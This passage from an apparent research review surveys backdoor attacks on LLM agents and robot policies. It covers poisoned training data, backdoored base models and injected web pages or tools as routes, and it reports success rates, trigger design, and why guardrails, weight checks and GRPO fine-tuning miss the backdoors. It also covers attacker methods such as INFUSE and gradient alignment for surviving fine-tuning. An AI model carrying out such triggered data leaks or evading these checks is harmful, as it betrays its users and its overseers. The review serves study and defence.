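| Recorded examples | Some of the user's training data | 2.5% (τ-Bench), 1% (WebArena) | 97.1% | 99.1% |
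| Base model | A finished model, which the user then fine-tunes on clean data | 50% (τ-Bench), 25% (WebArena), before release | Above 90% | 100% |
| Environment | A web page or tool that another agent visits while recording examples | 5% (τ-Bench), 2.3% (WebArena) | 100% | 91.7% |

Of these routes, the second threatens users who download a model. It uses a much larger share of poisoned data than the others, but that is no obstacle for the model's publisher.

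In the third route, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's reply. A larger "teacher" model follows the instruction while generating training examples, and the user's model is then fine-tuned on those examples. The hidden instruction is also the trigger, so the attack may look like ordinary prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in outside text. Boisvert and colleagues tested the same text before fine-tuning and found that it worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, so most of the effect on τ-Bench and about half of it on WebArena came from the training.

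Poisoning 200 of the τ-Bench examples (5%) made the attack succeed in 99.7% of tasks on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but in only 47% on a model with 3 billion. Forty poisoned examples had no effect, but the success rate jumped from 1% with 80 examples to 97% with 100.

Task performance did not reveal the backdoor, because fine-tuning on the poisoned examples improved the agents about as much as fine-tuning on clean ones. This depended on the harmful action. An agent that sends data in the background can still finish its task. When the attack instead sent the web agent to a site the attacker controlled, it succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because it had left the site where the work was.

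### Meaningful and random triggers

Boisvert and colleagues found that arbitrary text makes a poor trigger, although an arbitrary patch works well on Atari screens. They compared natural phrases, hidden in a part of the page that describes its contents to screen readers, with meaningless strings of request and session numbers. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

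| Trigger | Success, 5% of examples poisoned | Success, 25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, 100 tokens | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Meaningful, 500 tokens | 90.9% | About 100% |
| Random, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the model needs more examples to learn a string that lacks natural language patterns. With the random 100-token trigger, raising the poisoned share from 5% to 25% also reduced task success from 21.6% to 11.4%.

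This is bad for defenders because strange strings are the easiest triggers to search for. Such strings can still work, however. Syros and colleagues succeeded with a short artificial keyword, although they used up to half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and the poisoned examples spelled out the response in the model's reasoning.

### Guardrails and weight checks

Four guardrail models, separate models that flag harmful content, were little help in finding the poisoned examples. On directly poisoned τ-Bench data, the most sensitive one caught 7.8% of them. It also wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean examples, because customer-service records contain many addresses and card numbers. The best result came on web data from the third route, where one guardrail caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. But more than 370 would have remained, and 225 were enough to give the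 web attack some success.

A different defence compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack by the backdoored base models, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless web tasks. These false alarms occurred because the data used to define normal behaviour did not match the agent's actual work closely enough. A user who downloads an agent for a new purpose is likely to have the same problem.

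### Why rewarding good work leaves the backdoor in place

Boisvert and colleagues also further trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

The training method, GRPO, lets the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

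advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the agent makes four attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 1 and the failed ones −1. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. Because none of the four attempts contained the trigger, the agent's response to the trigger never appeared, and training had no chance to correct it.

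Encountering the trigger by chance during training would not remove the backdoor either. If all four attempts complete the task and two of them also leak the customer's data, all four earn a reward of 1. No attempt has an advantage over the others, so training does not discourage the leak. A user could fix this by penalising leaks, but only if the trigger appeared during training.

The absence of a signal against the backdoor does not guarantee that it survives, because training on other inputs changes the same weights. Zhan and colleagues approximate the side effect of one training step as

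backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − η · (G_backdoor · G_clean)

The backdoor loss measures how unlikely the model is to give the harmful response to the trigger, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. The clean loss measures how unlikely the model is to give good responses to ordinary tasks. Each G is a gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the corresponding loss fastest, and η is the step size. Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor by accident when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposing directions.

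### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

In the models Zhan and colleagues tested, supervised fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the backdoor. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the harmful action was a command that uploaded passwords and other secrets. The table adds results from the two other studies. In all three studies, the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning.

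| Model | Further training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Supervised | 100% | 20% |
| The same model | Then reinforcement learning | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | Supervised | 100% | 7% |
| The same model | Then reinforcement learning | 7% | 8% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.6% |
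| Syros and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Reinforcement learning, by the attacker | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues, 9 billion weights | Reinforcement learning, by the attacker | 84.1% | 83.8% |

The reinforcement-learning results agree with one another, but the supervised fine-tuning results conflict. The backdoored base models of Boisvert and colleagues kept attack success rates above 90% after training on thousands of clean examples. The studies used different tasks and backdoors. They also counted successes differently, which may explain part of the gap. Zhan and colleagues checked a single response to the trigger, whereas Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task. If an agent had an independent 20% chance of leaking data each time it met the trigger, it would leak data in 67% of tasks where it met the trigger five times.

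An attacker can also prepare the backdoor for the user's training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the 7-billion-weight model before release to strengthen the backdoor and align the two gradients. The attack success rate was 74% instead of 20% after the user's supervised fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement learning. On the 30-billion-weight model, it was 37% after fine-tuning and 36% after reinforcement learning.

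However, the larger model would have been hard to pass off as genuine. Planting the original backdoor had reduced the number of software problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, so anyone who compared it with the public version would have noticed. The experiments also cover only one kind of work and one harmful action.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early evidence that backdoors can survive further training. Its models inserted security flaws into code when a trigger appeared. In Zhan and colleagues' summary, this behaviour survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Huang and colleagues add that it could also survive supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training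 may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

Later results for methods designed to remove backdoors are more encouraging. Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, in a model that already had an unknown one. They then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping that this would remove the unknown backdoor too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. Training the model to continue the user's task despite the known trigger then reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse achieved the same reduction in 14 of 18 runs.

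The network kept some representations of the original trigger even after the behaviour had gone. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion weights, and its backdoors, unlike those of Zhan and colleagues, were not designed to persist. When the attacker had planted several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger flagged 36 of 41 language models backdoored to produce a fixed harmful output and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The review also reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which works on a network's internal activations, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

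Other removal methods require more than a downloader has. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes the defender already knows the trigger and can insert it into any prompt.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn from recorded demonstrations, so attacks on them resemble poisoned supervised fine-tuning more than they resemble the attacks on Atari agents or the TurtleBot3.

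In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. The trigger combined an object in view with the word "magic" in the instruction. In simulation, three models performed the sequence in an average of 58.4% of triggered trials. The rate was 81.5% on one set of tasks but 28.1% on the most varied set, which had few demonstrations.

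Li and colleagues also tested a real Franka robot arm, with a blue cube as the object. The arm carried out the attacker's sequence, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in the bin, in 50% of triggered trials. Without the trigger, it completed its normal task in 60%. They do not report how well an arm without a backdoor did, so the backdoor's effect on normal performance is unclear. The low success rate on the normal task also suggests that the attack failed partly because the robot was not very good at moving things. A simpler attack, meant to open the gripper, worked in only 20% of trials on the real arm, compared with more than 90% in simulation.

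The defences tested in simulation were either weak or unusable. Asking a second language model to check the instructions reduced the attack success rate on one model from 75.4% to 54.7%. Adding a protective sentence to the start of each instruction stopped the attack completely, but also made the robot fail all its normal tasks.

Users often fine-tune a downloaded robot model for their own equipment, so a backdoor may have to survive that training. *BadVLA* (2025) reports average success rates of 96% to 98% for a backdoor that makes a simulated robot fail its task, and claims that the backdoor withstands fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) disputes that claim and proposes a rival attack, INFUSE, which places the backdoor in the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least. The table gives attack success rates after the user fine-tunes the model on clean data.

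| Attack | LIBERO (simulation) | SimplerEnv (simulation) | Real-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 31.7% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| INFUSE | 95.3% | 91.7% | 79.8% |

INFUSE's developers ran this comparison and had an interest in BadVLA doing badly, but the results fit those of Zhan and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a backdoor much less when the attacker designed it to survive fine-tuning. Models with the INFUSE backdoor completed 95.0% of their normal tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models, so a user would be unlikely to notice a difference.

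The highest attack success rate on a real arm is in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), which targets a policy not described as a vision-language-action model. The attacker altered five recorded episodes, a tenth of the training data, and used everyday objects from an industrial workspace as triggers. When a trigger was present, an xArm 6 robot dropped the item it was lifting in up to 10 of 10 runs.
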